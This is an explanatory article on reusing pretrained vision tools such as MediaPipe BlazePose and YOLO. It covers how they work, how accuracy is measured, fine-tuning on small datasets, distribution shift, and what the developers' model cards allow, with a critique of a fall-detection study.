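# Reusing pretrained vision tools such as MediaPipe and YOLO: benefits, distribution shift and retraining on small datasets

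## What MediaPipe and YOLO do and the three ways they are reused

MediaPipe and YOLO are software tools that locate things in camera images. MediaPipe, from Google, tracks the human body, hands and face, and outputs the coordinates of points such as the left knee or the tip of the nose. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a family of object detectors. A YOLO model outputs a rectangle around each object in a photograph and a name for the object, such as "dog" or "bus". People use both tools in farming, medicine, sport, driving, industrial inspection and surveillance, partly because anyone can download them and they can process live video in real time on modest hardware.

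Both tools are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, the developer runs it on images that people have labelled with the right answer, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. A pretrained model spares the user most of that work because it comes with weights already learned from a large general dataset. The user can run the model as it is or continue training it on a smaller set of their own labelled images, which is called fine-tuning.

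A pretrained model's weights depend on the images it was trained on. A greenhouse at dusk or a hospital corridor may look quite different from those images, which engineers call distribution shift. The model returns boxes or coordinates in the same format either way, so a user can easily miss when they become unreliable.

### How YOLO turns an image into boxes

Before YOLO, the leading detectors worked in two stages: one part of the network proposed regions that might contain an object, and another part classified each region. The first YOLO, in 2015, removed the proposal stage. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review of the YOLO family by Sapkota and Karkee (2026), describes this change as treating detection as a single regression problem, with one pass through the network predicting all the bounding boxes and class probabilities. Later versions have replaced most of the original components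 but kept the single pass.

YOLO26, the current release from Ultralytics, can process an image scaled to 640 by 640 pixels. The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of layers that turns pixels into features. A feature is a number that is high where the image contains a certain pattern, such as an edge or a texture in the early layers, or a larger shape such as a wheel in the later ones. The neck, a further set of layers, then merges fine and coarse features so that each position carries both detail and context. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as three grids of features, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide.

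The final layers, called the head, then produce one candidate for each grid cell. Each candidate has four numbers that define a box and a score for each class of object. The grids have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, so the head produces 8,400 candidates for every image, even one that contains no objects.

A candidate's confidence score is its highest class score, a number between 0 and 1. The software discards candidates that score below a threshold, which the user can change; Ultralytics sets it at 0.25 in its online demonstration. For some sets of images, a score of 0.8 may mean roughly an 80% chance that the box is right, but the way the score is calculated doesn't guarantee this.

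Several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same object, so the head can output half a dozen overlapping boxes for one dog. Most detectors remove the extras by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains, until it has gone through the whole list. NMS works well when objects are apart, but if one cow stands half behind another, it can delete the correct box for one of them.

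YOLO26 can run without NMS. It has two heads that share a backbone and neck and are trained together. For the one-to-many head, training matches up to ten candidates to each object, so this head normally produces duplicates and needs NMS. For the one-to-one head, training matches only one candidate to each object, which lowers the scores of neighbouring candidates. This head outputs at most 300 boxes, which need only the confidence filter. Jocher and colleagues report that using it lowers mAP, the standard accuracy score for detectors, by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

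When Ultralytics launched YOLO26 on 14 January 2026, the selling point was its one-to-one head, which works without duplicate removal (NMS), as the title of Vina's article *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment* shows. The developers' June 2026 paper still describes this head as the default, but according to Ultralytics' *New Release*, a September 2026 note on version 8.4.142 of its software package, the default is now the one-to-many head with NMS, and the NMS-free head is an option. Ultralytics made the change for a small gain in accuracy on the standard benchmark, though it adds in its guide to the two heads that this does not guarantee a gain on every dataset. Descriptions of YOLO26 as a detector without duplicate removal are therefore out of date. A program that loads the same weights and sets no option can also get its boxes from a different head after a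 software update, so earlier validation may no longer apply.

Most released YOLO weights come from training on COCO, a public benchmark of everyday photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 categories. Jocher and colleagues first trained YOLO26 on Objects365, another large collection, and then fine-tuned it on COCO, so the file that users download has already been fine-tuned. The smallest version has 2.4 million weights and the largest has 55.7 million.

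COCO's categories include person, car, dog, chair and apple, but not tomato, tumour or cracked weld. A detector with COCO weights therefore cannot label a tomato correctly. It may draw a box around the tomato and label it "apple" or "orange", or miss it.

### Versions

Several groups have released detectors under the YOLO name, so the version numbers don't represent a single product line. Joseph Redmon and colleagues developed the first three versions between 2015 and 2018. The second added anchor boxes, preset shapes that the network adjusts to fit the object, and the third made predictions at several scales. In 2020, Alexey Bochkovskiy and colleagues released YOLOv4, and Ultralytics released YOLOv5. Sapkota and Karkee see YOLOv5's lasting contribution as less the detector than the software around it, which made training and deployment much simpler. The Chinese company Meituan released YOLOv6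 in 2022. Ultralytics dropped anchor boxes in YOLOv8 (2023), and researchers at Tsinghua University showed how to do without NMS in YOLOv10 (2024). Ultralytics released YOLO11 in 2024, other groups released the next two versions, and Ultralytics then released YOLO26.

In November 2026, Ultralytics listed YOLO26 as its latest release and recommended it for new projects, with YOLO11 as the mature alternative. YOLO27 was still a preview, with no launch date or downloadable weights. Sapkota and Karkee review YOLO27 and give preliminary COCO results of 42.3 to 60.4 mAP, but they advise caution until the final weights and independent evaluations are available.

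### When a box counts as correct

A detector's box almost never matches the true box to the pixel, so a test needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the true box around a bird measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share an area of 80 by 100, or 8,000 square pixels, and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 square pixels. The IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. The detector's box is correct if the test requires an IoU of 0.5, but if the test requires 0.7, the box is a false alarm and the bird counts as missed.

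Mean average precision (mAP) builds on this rule. For one class, the tester sorts all the boxes by confidence score and goes down the list, computing precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Say the test images contain three birds and the detector produces four boxes, of which the first and third are correct. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. After the third, both are 2/3. The detector misses the third bird. Average precision is the area under the curve that these points trace, here 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.56. The mAP is the mean over all classes, usually multiplied by 100 in tables.

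The two common versions differ in strictness. mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5. mAP50-95 averages the result over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the misplaced bird box would pass at only four of them. The two scores can differ widely. For its smallest YOLO26 model for rotated boxes, Ultralytics reports an mAP50 of 78.9 and an mAP50-95 of 52.4. A loose box is good enough for counting birds but may not be for guiding a robot arm to grasp a fruit.

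mAP also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a model's scores all fell by half, its mAP would stay exactly the same, and yet a program that keeps boxes above 0.25 would lose every detection that used to score between 0.25 and 0.5. A good mAP is no evidence that a particular threshold suits a particular camera.

### How MediaPipe follows a body

MediaPipe tracks the body with BlazePose, which Bazarevsky, Grishchenko and colleagues (*BlazePose*, 2020) designed at Google to run in real time on a phone. BlazePose uses two networks to estimate 33 landmarks, or keypoints, on the body, from the nose down to the tips of the feet.

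The detector runs first and finds the person by their face, because a face is fairly rigid, varies less in appearance than a body and has strong contrast. Bodies bend, and when people wave or hug, their boxes overlap in ways that NMS handles badly. The detector also uses the face to estimate the midpoint of the hips, the size of a circle that encloses the whole body, and the tilt of the line from hips to shoulders. The software uses these estimates to cut out a square centred on the hips and rotated so that the trunk is upright.

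The tracker takes this crop, places the 33 landmarks and outputs a score for whether a person is there. As long as the score stays high enough, the software computes the crop for the next video frame from the current landmarks. It runs the detector again only when the tracker loses the person. This saves a lot of computation, but it also makes each frame depend on the one before, so badly placed landmarks in one frame can shift the crop for the next. Bazarevsky and colleagues partly allowed for this by training the tracker on crops with up to 10% error in scale and position. They kept the range of angles and sizes narrow so that a smaller network would be enough.

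The design assumes that the head is visible, which its developers call a strong assumption, so it fails at the start if the camera films only legs on a treadmill. Bazarevsky and colleagues also trained the tracker to estimate hidden joints by covering parts of the training images with coloured rectangles. It therefore outputs coordinates for a knee behind a desk just as it does for a visible one, and only a separate visibility value distinguishes the two. A program that ignores this value will treat guesses about hidden joints as measurements.

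The training set had 60,000 images of people in common poses and 25,000 of people doing fitness exercises, all labelled by hand. The developers counted a landmark as correct if it lay within 20% of the person's torso length from the true point, which allows an error of 10 centimetres on a 50-centimetre torso. The larger of two BlazePose models got 84.1% of points right on varied everyday poses and 84.5% on yoga and fitness poses, against 87.8% and 83.4% for OpenPose, a much slower desktop system. Human annotators who relabelled the everyday images reached 97.2%. The comparison covered only the 17 points that both systems share, which excludes BlazePose's extra points on the hands and feet. This accuracy may be enough for a fitness app, but a clinic that wants a joint angle to within a few degrees would need a different test.

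According to Google's *Pose landmark detection guide*, the current version still consists of a detector and a landmark model in three sizes (lite, full and heavy), and the landmarks are now three-dimensional, with depth estimated from a single camera. The detection, presence and tracking thresholds all default to 0.5. Google describes the bundle as optimised for on-device fitness applications and publishes a model card describing its limits.

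### Running, extending and retraining

The simplest way to reuse a tool is to run it as shipped. With YOLO this takes two short commands, one to load the weights and one to run the model on an image. The user doesn't need to label data or train the model. The developer's list of classes comes with the weights.

A thread under Ultralytics' list of models shows how confusing that inheritance can be. A user ran a pretrained YOLOv8 on images from a lidar, a laser scanner, and judged by eye that it outlined cars well. But the model scored an mAP50 of only about 0.1 out of 100 on 50 images the user had labelled. Glenn Jocher, the company's founder, first mentioned several possible causes and later settled on the gap between colour photographs and lidar images. The printed results suggest that the cause was mismatched class numbers. The user's file numbered cars as class 0 and people as class 1,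 while in COCO's numbering 0 is a person and 1 a bicycle. The run finished normally, but the software listed the user's labels as 473 people and 18 bicycles, so a correct box around a car would have counted as a mistake.

A user can also keep the tool unchanged and feed its output to a small new classifier. *On-device, Real-time Body Pose Tracking with MediaPipe BlazePose* (Bazarevsky and Grishchenko, 2020) gives the example of an app that counts squats and push-ups. BlazePose supplies the landmarks for each frame, and either a small extra network or a lookup identifies the pose. The lookup compares the distances between pairs of joints with those of stored poses and picks the closest. Each of the 33 landmarks has two coordinates and a visibility value, so the classifier takes 99 numbers instead of the 196,608 colour values in the tracker's 256 by 256 pixel crop. With so few inputs, it can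 learn from few examples. But because it doesn't receive the image, it can't correct the tracker's mistakes, such as an ankle placed on the leg of a chair.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Google's *MediaPipe Model Maker* is a tool for retraining object detectors, gesture recognisers and several kinds of classifier. It replaces the model's last few layers, which sort features into categories, with new ones built from the user's data. It keeps the earlier layers, with an option to adjust some of them. Removing the old layers also removes the old categories. In Google's own example, a model that recognised 30 kinds of item recognises only the 10 new ones it was retrained on. This loss is by design and is separate from forgetting, in which the retained layers themselves lose abilities. Model Maker also cannot change a model's task, for example by turning an image classifier into a detector.

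The same applies to YOLO. With COCO's 80 classes, the one-to-many head produces 84 numbers per cell, four for the box and 80 for the class scores. A detector for three kinds of weed needs seven numbers per cell. The backbone can start from its COCO weights, but the part of the head that scores classes must be trained from scratch on the user's images alone.

Google recommends about 100 images per class for retraining and says fewer may be enough. Jocher suggested that a user who wanted to detect 15 Chinese symbols start with 100 to 200 per class and add more until the validation score levels off. This advice is sensible, but that score is measured on the user's own images. Model Maker typically sets aside 80% of the data for training, 10% for testing and the rest for validation, which means checks during development. With 100 images per class, that leaves ten test images for each, so a single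 image changes the accuracy for its class by ten percentage points. Ultralytics' software keeps the weights from whichever round of training scored best on the validation images. If all the images come from one greenhouse, this picks the best detector for that greenhouse, and the final test is an in-domain test, meaning it uses images from the same source as the training data. An out-of-domain test would need images from somewhere else.

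A pretrained model may now supply the labels too. In a press release of 2 December 2026, Ultralytics (2026) announced a model that draws boxes from a plain-language description such as "person in a high-vis vest". A team can use it to label a dataset, review the boxes and train a YOLO on the result. The company estimates that labelling 1,000 images by hand can take half a day. Labelling this way saves time, but the team still has to review the boxes properly. If the labelling model regularly misses people who crouch and nobody corrects the boxes, the new detector will learn to miss them too. These misses will not lower its test score, because the test images were labelled the same way.

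### Three kinds of shift

In all three kinds of reuse, a model's accuracy in a new setting depends on how that setting differs from the training data. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard definitions of these differences. In the notation used here, x is an image and y is the correct output, which for a detector is a list of boxes and object names. P_train is the probability distribution of the training data, and P_use is the distribution of the images the model is used on.

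In covariate shift the images change and the right answer for any given image stays the same:

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_use(y|x)

Xu's example is a detector for a driving camera, trained mostly on daytime images but also used at night. A lorry in the dark is still a lorry, so the relationship between images and correct labels has not changed, but few of the training images resemble those the detector must label at night.

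In label shift the mix of answers changes, while each kind of object looks as it did before:

P_train(y) ≠ P_use(y), while P_train(x|y) = P_use(x|y)

A developer might train a model to detect cracked ceramic tiles from a camera above a conveyor belt. Only 2% of the tiles on the belt are cracked, so to collect enough examples, the developer uses a training set in which half are. If a certain dark line is four times as common on cracked tiles as on sound ones, a tile with the line has a (4 × 0.5) / (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.8 probability of being cracked in the training set. On the belt, the probability is (4 × 0.02) / (4 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98), or about 0.08. Even a model that learned its task perfectly would still give the tile on the belt a confidence score of 0.8, and about 92% of the alarms at that score would be false.

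In concept shift the images stay the same and the right answers change:

P_train(y|x) ≠ P_use(y|x), while P_train(x) = P_use(x)

In the tile camera example, the manufacturer might tighten its standard so that hairline marks that used to pass as glaze now count as cracks. The detector would still apply the old rule, even though the tiles, lamp and lens haven't changed.

Shifts of only one kind are rare. Nightfall, for example, darkens the road and also changes how many pedestrians and lorries are on it. The distinction still matters because some shifts can be detected without labelling new images and others can't. Xu's method reduces each image to a few numbers and runs a statistical test of whether two sets of images differ, which can detect the change from day to night. Comparing images can't detect a strict concept shift, because the images stay the same and only their correct labels change.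 Someone has to check a sample of tiles against the new standard.

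## Surveys and developers' documents: where the tools are used and what they were built for

People have used MediaPipe and YOLO in many settings that the developers never tested. Literature reviews give some idea of how widely the tools are used. The best source on what the developers intended is the model card, a short document in which a developer states what a model is for, which images it was trained on and how well it performed in tests.

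### Where people use the tools

Sapkota and Karkee note that object detection is also important in robotics. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026) describes YOLO-based systems that sort goods in warehouses, find scratches and misaligned parts on assembly lines, recognise patients' postures and monitor crops from drones. These examples show a wide range of uses, but not how many systems are running or how well they work.

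The experiment by Niżeniec and colleagues better illustrates a typical application. They retrained YOLO models with COCO weights to recognise 23 kinds of workshop tool, using 439 training images. A single camera position, even lighting and a smooth background made the images very uniform. The team then added noise, blur, rotation and changes of colour and brightness to produce 12,292 training images, 28 versions of each original. For testing they used 162 more images from the same collection, along with distorted copies. A darkened copy tests whether the detector works in less light, but the bench, background and camera angle are the same, so the result can't show how the detector would perform above a different robot.

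Farming studies often have the same limitation. In *Computer Vision by YOLOs for Detection of Major Diseases in Vietnamese Custard*, Do and Vo (2026) trained three YOLO versions using a collection of 996 photographs of custard apples from gardens in Binh Duong, Vietnam, covering five diseases and pests. The best version reached an mAP50 of 90.4 on 200 validation images from the same collection. Do and Vo also report an accuracy of nearly 88% on images from outside the training set, but not how many there were or where they came from. Their precision figures are also inconsistent. Overall precision was 0.895, but the highest of the five class values was 0.88, and an average can't exceed its highest component, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests or confidence thresholds.

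According to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026), many weed-detection studies still use a single dataset, which makes it hard to judge how well their detectors would work on other farms.

In rehabilitation research, Domènech-Garcia, Marimon and colleagues (2026), in *Markerless Motion Capture for Human Movement Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 52 studies that tracked people's bodies from video without attaching markers or sensors. The most common tool was DeepLabCut, which users train to track points of their own choice (26% of studies), followed by OpenPose (19%) and Theia3D (15%). The review cites five studies for MediaPipe and one for BlazePose. Most of the 52 studies either used a pretrained tool without retraining it or gave no information about training.

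These percentages don't measure each tool's overall popularity. The search required the word "markerless" or a close equivalent, so it would miss a paper on sign language or fall detection that used neither. Domènech-Garcia and colleagues left out studies that only drew boxes around people, which rules out most work with YOLO. They also excluded set-ups with several cameras, although they describe Theia3D, the third most common tool in their count, as a system that combines several views.

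The review was meant to assess these tools for children's clinics, but only seven of the 52 studies dealt exclusively with infants or children, and 46% examined healthy people. The reviewers recorded each study's participants, software, camera, dataset size and accuracy measure, but their list of variables doesn't include whether a study tested its system on data from another source. A clinic therefore can't tell from the review how many of the reported accuracies have been reproduced on other data.

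*Perception, assessment, and coaching* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of computer vision for rehabilitation, cites an earlier finding that developers mostly train these models on healthy people imitating patients. It adds that the systems tend to fail when a wheelchair hides part of the body or when the patient is lying in bed.

Reviews of these tools in sport list applications but rarely count them. *Commercial vision sensors and AI-based pose estimation frameworks for markerless motion analysis* (Edriss, Romagnoli and colleagues, 2025) describes how MediaPipe has been used to measure leg angles in artistic swimming, to compare how far advanced and beginner pickleball players bend their knees, and to screen athletes with a phone for the risk of a knee-ligament injury. The swimming and pickleball studies come from the reviewers' own group.

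In sign language research, convenience seems to explain much of MediaPipe's success. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025) describes MediaPipe Holistic, which tracks the body, hands and face together, as the field's most used pose format, and attributes this to the lack of an equally easy way to extract more expressive 3D poses. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (2026) notes that translation systems often do best with raw video, though poses give them far fewer numbers to process. Few studies have compared trackers for this purpose. MediaPipe did better than OpenPose in several, but one group got better results with another tool, MMPose.

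All of these reviews draw on published papers, so they leave out farms that use YOLO without writing about it and projects abandoned because the detector didn't work.

### What Google built BlazePose for

Google's model card for BlazePose, MediaPipe's body tracker, is dated 22 June 2021. It lists the intended uses as augmented reality (graphics laid over a camera image), pose and gesture recognition, fitness and repetition counting, and measuring angles and distances. The last of these could cover a physiotherapist measuring how far a knee bends, although the card gives entertainment as the primary application and states that the model is not intended for "human life-critical decisions".

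The card excludes several other uses:

- images with more than one person
- people further than about 4 metres from the camera
- people whose heads are not visible
- applications that need accurate depth in metres
- any form of surveillance or identity recognition

Some of these limits follow from the design, such as the need for a visible head, since the detector looks for faces. The card doesn't explain the 4-metre limit, but the detector works on an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. If the camera's view covers 5 metres from top to bottom, a face 20 centimetres high is only about nine pixels high in that image. The one-person limit may be partly out of date, since developers can raise the maximum number of people from its default of one, according to *Pose Landmarker*, Google's current guide to the software.

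The exclusion of metric depth is easy to overlook. Annotators can mark a knee in a photograph but not its distance from the camera, so Google estimated depth by fitting a 3D model of the human body to the 2D points. One of the tracker's outputs gives depth only up to scale, so a user can see which hand is closer to the camera but not by how many centimetres. Another gives positions in metres from the centre of the hips. Google tested only the 2D coordinates, so the card contains no depth accuracy figure for either output. In the current guide, Google describes the second output as "real-world meters", and a user who reads only the guide could easily mistake the estimates for measurements.

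Google checked the model qualitatively for people with missing limbs or prostheses and reports that it "degrades gracefully by predicting average point location". So if someone has no left foot, the tracker still outputs a left ankle roughly where one would normally be. This may be harmless in a game, but software that analyses walking in a clinic could calculate a stride length from an ankle that doesn't exist. This would be a silent failure, because the wrong output would raise no error and lower no score the user is watching.

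The card for MediaPipe's face detector lists similar limits. Bazarevsky and Kartynnik (2021) exclude surveillance, crowd counting and faces more than about 5 metres away. They also ask users to consider whether their images differ significantly from the smartphone pictures used to train the model.

### What the fairness test shows

Google tested BlazePose on 1,400 images, 100 from each of 14 regions, to check whether it works equally well for different groups of people. Annotators also recorded each person's apparent gender and rated their skin tone on a scale from 1 to 6. A landmark counted as correct if its position was off by no more than 20% of torso length, the same limit as in the original BlazePose tests, and the model also correctly predicted whether it was visible. The table shows the percentage of correct landmarks for the three sizes of the model.

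| | Lite | Full | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 regions | 93.8 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Lowest and highest region | 90.3–95.4 | 94.6–97.8 | 97.0–99.0 |
| Lowest and highest skin tone | 91.4–96.3 | 94.7–97.2 | 97.7–98.8 |
| Women and men | 93.1 and 94.7 | 96.0 and 97.3 | 97.9 and 98.9 |

Google defined unfairness as a gap of more than 7.5 percentage points between groups, about three times the disagreement between human annotators. All three models stayed below this threshold. The lite model had the largest gap, 5.1 points between regions.

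This is useful evidence, and many models come with nothing like it. But some of the groups are very small. Only 1.3% of the images, about 18, show people with the lightest skin tone. Suppose the tracker failed badly on 5% of people in this group. A sample of 18 would have about a 40% chance (0.95^18) of including none of them.

A more basic limitation is that the test images came from the same source as the training images. All were taken with the back cameras of smartphones through an augmented-reality app. The test therefore covers people who live in different places and look different, but the type of camera and the occasion are much the same, and adding more regions wouldn't change that.

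The effect is easy to see if accuracy in use is written as a weighted average:

accuracy in use = Σ P_use(c) × A(c)

Here c is a type of image, such as "standing person, phone camera" or "person on the floor, wall camera". P_use(c) is how often that type occurs in use, and A(c) is the model's accuracy on it. A test set with no images of a type provides no estimate of A(c) for it. Suppose 90% of the frames in someone's home resemble Google's test images and the other 10% show a person on the floor, the frames that matter most for a fall detector. If the heavy model keeps its 98.3% score on the first group and its accuracy on the second is unknown, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%.

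Google also ran the test in tracking mode, where the software already has a good crop of the person from the previous frame. The score therefore doesn't reflect how often the detector fails to find a person.

Even within one source, the mix of test images can change a score considerably. Bazarevsky and Kartynnik report that 99.8% of the face detector's boxes were correct for both genders when every test image contained exactly one face, but only 89.3% were correct in the regional test. For each region, they used 60 images with faces and the same 40 images without faces. They don't explain the lower figure, but false alarms on those 40 images would account for it and for the narrow range of regional scores, from 88.1% to 89.6%. A camera above a quiet doorway films an empty scene for most of the day, so an even larger share of its detections could be false.

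### A fall detector checked against the card

Do and Le (2025), in *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification*, built a system for the care of older people that films a room and sounds an alarm when someone falls. MediaPipe Pose, used unchanged, supplies the landmarks. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences, then classifies each set of 30 frames as "fall" or "no fall". The table compares the system with the conditions in Google's card.

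| Condition in the card | The system of Do and Le |
|---|---|
| Mainly for entertainment, not for life-critical decisions | Alerts carers when an older person falls |
| No surveillance | A Hikvision security camera films continuously |
| One person in view | One person in each live test, but other occupants can cause missed falls |
| Within about 4 metres | Distances not stated |
| Head visible | Not stated, and furniture can hide parts of the body |
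| No need for accurate metric depth | Depth is one of four inputs for each landmark |
| Quality may drop in poor light | Landmark accuracy falls from about 95% to 85% below 50 lux |

The system conflicts most clearly with the first condition. If it misses a fall, an injured person may lie on the floor for hours, and Do and Le describe falls as a leading cause of injury-related deaths. It is less clear whether the system also counts as surveillance, because Google doesn't define the word. Google may not have meant to include a camera that someone has agreed to have in their own living room, but Do and Le also recommend their system for "security monitoring".

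Distance could be a problem even in an ordinary room. Do and Le mention limited coverage only for areas larger than 20 square metres, but opposite corners of a square room that size are 6.3 metres apart. If the camera is in one corner, about 63% of the floor (12.6 square metres) is within 4 metres of it, and less if it is mounted high on the wall.

The use of depth is easier to defend, because the LSTM only needs depth values that change in a consistent way when someone falls, not the exact distance between a shoulder and the hip in front of it. The card contains no test of depth, so it is uncertain whether the values change consistently.

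Falls are also difficult for the tracker. The card gives a tolerance of about 8 degrees of tilt in the crop. The tracker sets the crop's rotation from the previous frame's landmarks, which may be out of date because the body turns quickly during a fall.

Do and Le's system classified 227 of 228 test sequences correctly and raised no false alarms, but the test set may overlap with the training data. They cut each video into three overlapping sequences, and neighbouring ones share 20 of their 30 frames. They don't state whether they kept sequences from the same video together when they divided the data. If they didn't, the test set contains near-copies of training examples. They also don't explain the size of the test set. They report using 30% of the data for testing, which would be 156 of their 520 videos or 468 of the 1,560 sequences, rather than 228.

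Even if these problems didn't matter, the test would be too small to show how often the system raises false alarms, because it included only 111 sequences without a fall. When no errors occur in 111 independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. At 25 frames per second, a day contains 72,000 separate sequences of 30 frames, so a rate of 2.7% would mean nearly 2,000 false alarms a day. The actual number would probably be much lower, since many sequences would show an empty room or someone sitting still, but the test can't rule out a number high enough to make carers switch the system off.

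Do and Le also tested the system live. Participants walked around and fell on purpose, and the system detected 19 of the 20 falls. With so few falls, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The participants were aged 8 to 50, so none were in the age group the system is for. Each recording lasted two to five minutes and included at least one fall, so the whole test covered at most 100 minutes. Do and Le don't report how many false alarms occurred in that time. They give figures for poor light and hidden body parts only in the conclusion, and don't describe the tests behind them.

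### Going beyond the card

A model card describes what Google intended and tested in 2021, but it doesn't prove that the model fails under other conditions. A team with a better camera could find out fairly quickly whether the tracker still works at 5 metres. *Using MediaPipe to track upper-limb reaching movements after stroke* describes a proof of concept in which patients with impaired arm movements played a reaching game in five sessions in front of a single camera. MediaPipe supplied movement data for every patient. This is a necessary first step, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because the tracker outputs coordinates even for joints it can't locate properly. Comparisons with laboratory instruments are needed to measure the errors in joint angles.

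The amount of validation needed depends on the use. For the fall detector, a convincing test would need older participants, rooms that don't appear in the training videos and many days of ordinary footage. It would also need some real falls, since frail people can't safely act them out. These are rare, so collecting them would take a long time. Using the tool outside the card's limits may still be justified, but the people who deploy it would then have to show that it works.

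The ban on surveillance concerns a system's purpose, however, so it would still apply to a surveillance tracker that worked perfectly at 10 metres.

The licence doesn't enforce any of these limits. Google released BlazePose under the Apache License 2.0, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software without publishing their own code, as long as they keep the required notices. Ultralytics releases its YOLO software under the AGPL-3.0. A company that distributes a program built on that code, or lets people use a modified version over a network, must offer those people the source code under the same licence, unless it buys a commercial licence from Ultralytics. Neither open-source licence restricts what the software may be used for, and both disclaim any warranty. A hospital might choose MediaPipe over YOLO because of the licence, but the licence has no bearing on whether either tool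 is accurate enough for its patients.

Ultralytics publishes the size, speed and COCO scores of its YOLO weights, and the YOLO26 paper by Jocher and colleagues describes the training data and method. COCO scores help users compare detectors, but they don't show at what distance a model starts to miss people, how well it works in poor light, or whether it detects people with different skin tones equally well. Anyone using the "person" class in a safety system has to test these things separately.

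After fine-tuning, even the COCO score no longer applies to the model, and only the team that retrained it can document what it was built for. A model card for the custard-apple detector would need to state that the photographs came from gardens in Binh Duong in 2024 and 2025, so that a grower in another region would know to test the detector before using it.

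## Theory: why a small dataset can mislead

A test score applies only to the kind of images used in the test, so a grower in another region has to test the custard-apple detector again. When a team has only a few hundred images from one place, retraining on them can also damage the features that made the pretrained model useful, and the few images left for testing give a very imprecise score.

### Error on the test set and error in use

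With x and y as before, write f for a detector and loss(f(x), y) for the penalty for a wrong output, for instance 1 for a missed object and 0 for a found one. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, define a model's error as its average loss over a distribution of images. The same detector therefore has two errors:

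error on the test set = Σ P_test(x, y) × loss(f(x), y)

error in use = Σ P_use(x, y) × loss(f(x), y)

A tester estimates the first sum from a sample of labelled images. If all of them come from a greenhouse in daylight, P_test is zero for every night-time image, so night-time images add nothing to the first sum however badly the detector performs on them. The test therefore doesn't measure the error on these unfamiliar images, just as Google's test didn't measure BlazePose's accuracy for a person on the floor. Collecting more daytime images only makes the estimate for familiar images more precise.

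If a test set contains only daytime images, switching to a different accuracy measure won't show whether a detector works at night. Two detectors that give identical output on every daytime image will have the same mAP, recall and confidence scores on that test set, even if one of them draws no boxes at night.

In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to objects outside a detector's labelled classes. Their typical case is a COCO detector retrained on 247 images with 22 classes. The test images have labels only for those classes, so no score computed on them can show whether the detector still puts a box around other objects. For example, a detector loses no points for missing an unlabelled forklift in the background of a test image.

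A model with a higher test score will often also be more accurate on data from elsewhere. Bui and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Miller and others, who found that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy were strongly correlated across many models and kinds of shift. But a user can't tell from a test score alone how accurate a particular detector will be in a new place.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

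Ordinary training produces pairs of models much like the example of the detector that fails only at night. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training source. The model a team gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random initial weights.

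One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. With β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, it is also 0.2, so we can't tell the two epidemics apart from early case counts. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 30% at the peak of the second.

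D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The average fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

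The spread depended on the type of shift. For changes in brightness it was only 0.3 points, which few users would notice. Pretraining didn't remove the spread. The team also fine-tuned a larger network 30 times from the same pretrained weights. These models were much more accurate on pixelated images, at 55.5%. But the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

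A medical experiment is closer to how people reuse these tools. D'Amour and colleagues took a network with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning. The models performed similarly on the standard test set. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of test images (287 instead of 3,712) didn't easily explain the difference. For two of the models, the same confidence score meant nearly the same actual risk on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different risks on the new one. A clinic that set an alarm threshold using the familiar cameras could therefore get different results on the new one depending on which model it had.

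These experiments tested classifiers, which label a whole image without drawing boxes around objects. Bui and colleagues found a similar problem in YOLOX, a YOLO detector. Two versions with equal in-domain accuracy differed widely in how many unnamed objects their boxes still covered.

Underspecification is different from a flaw in the data that misleads every model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in those images, so retraining with another seed would probably produce a model that also relied on it.

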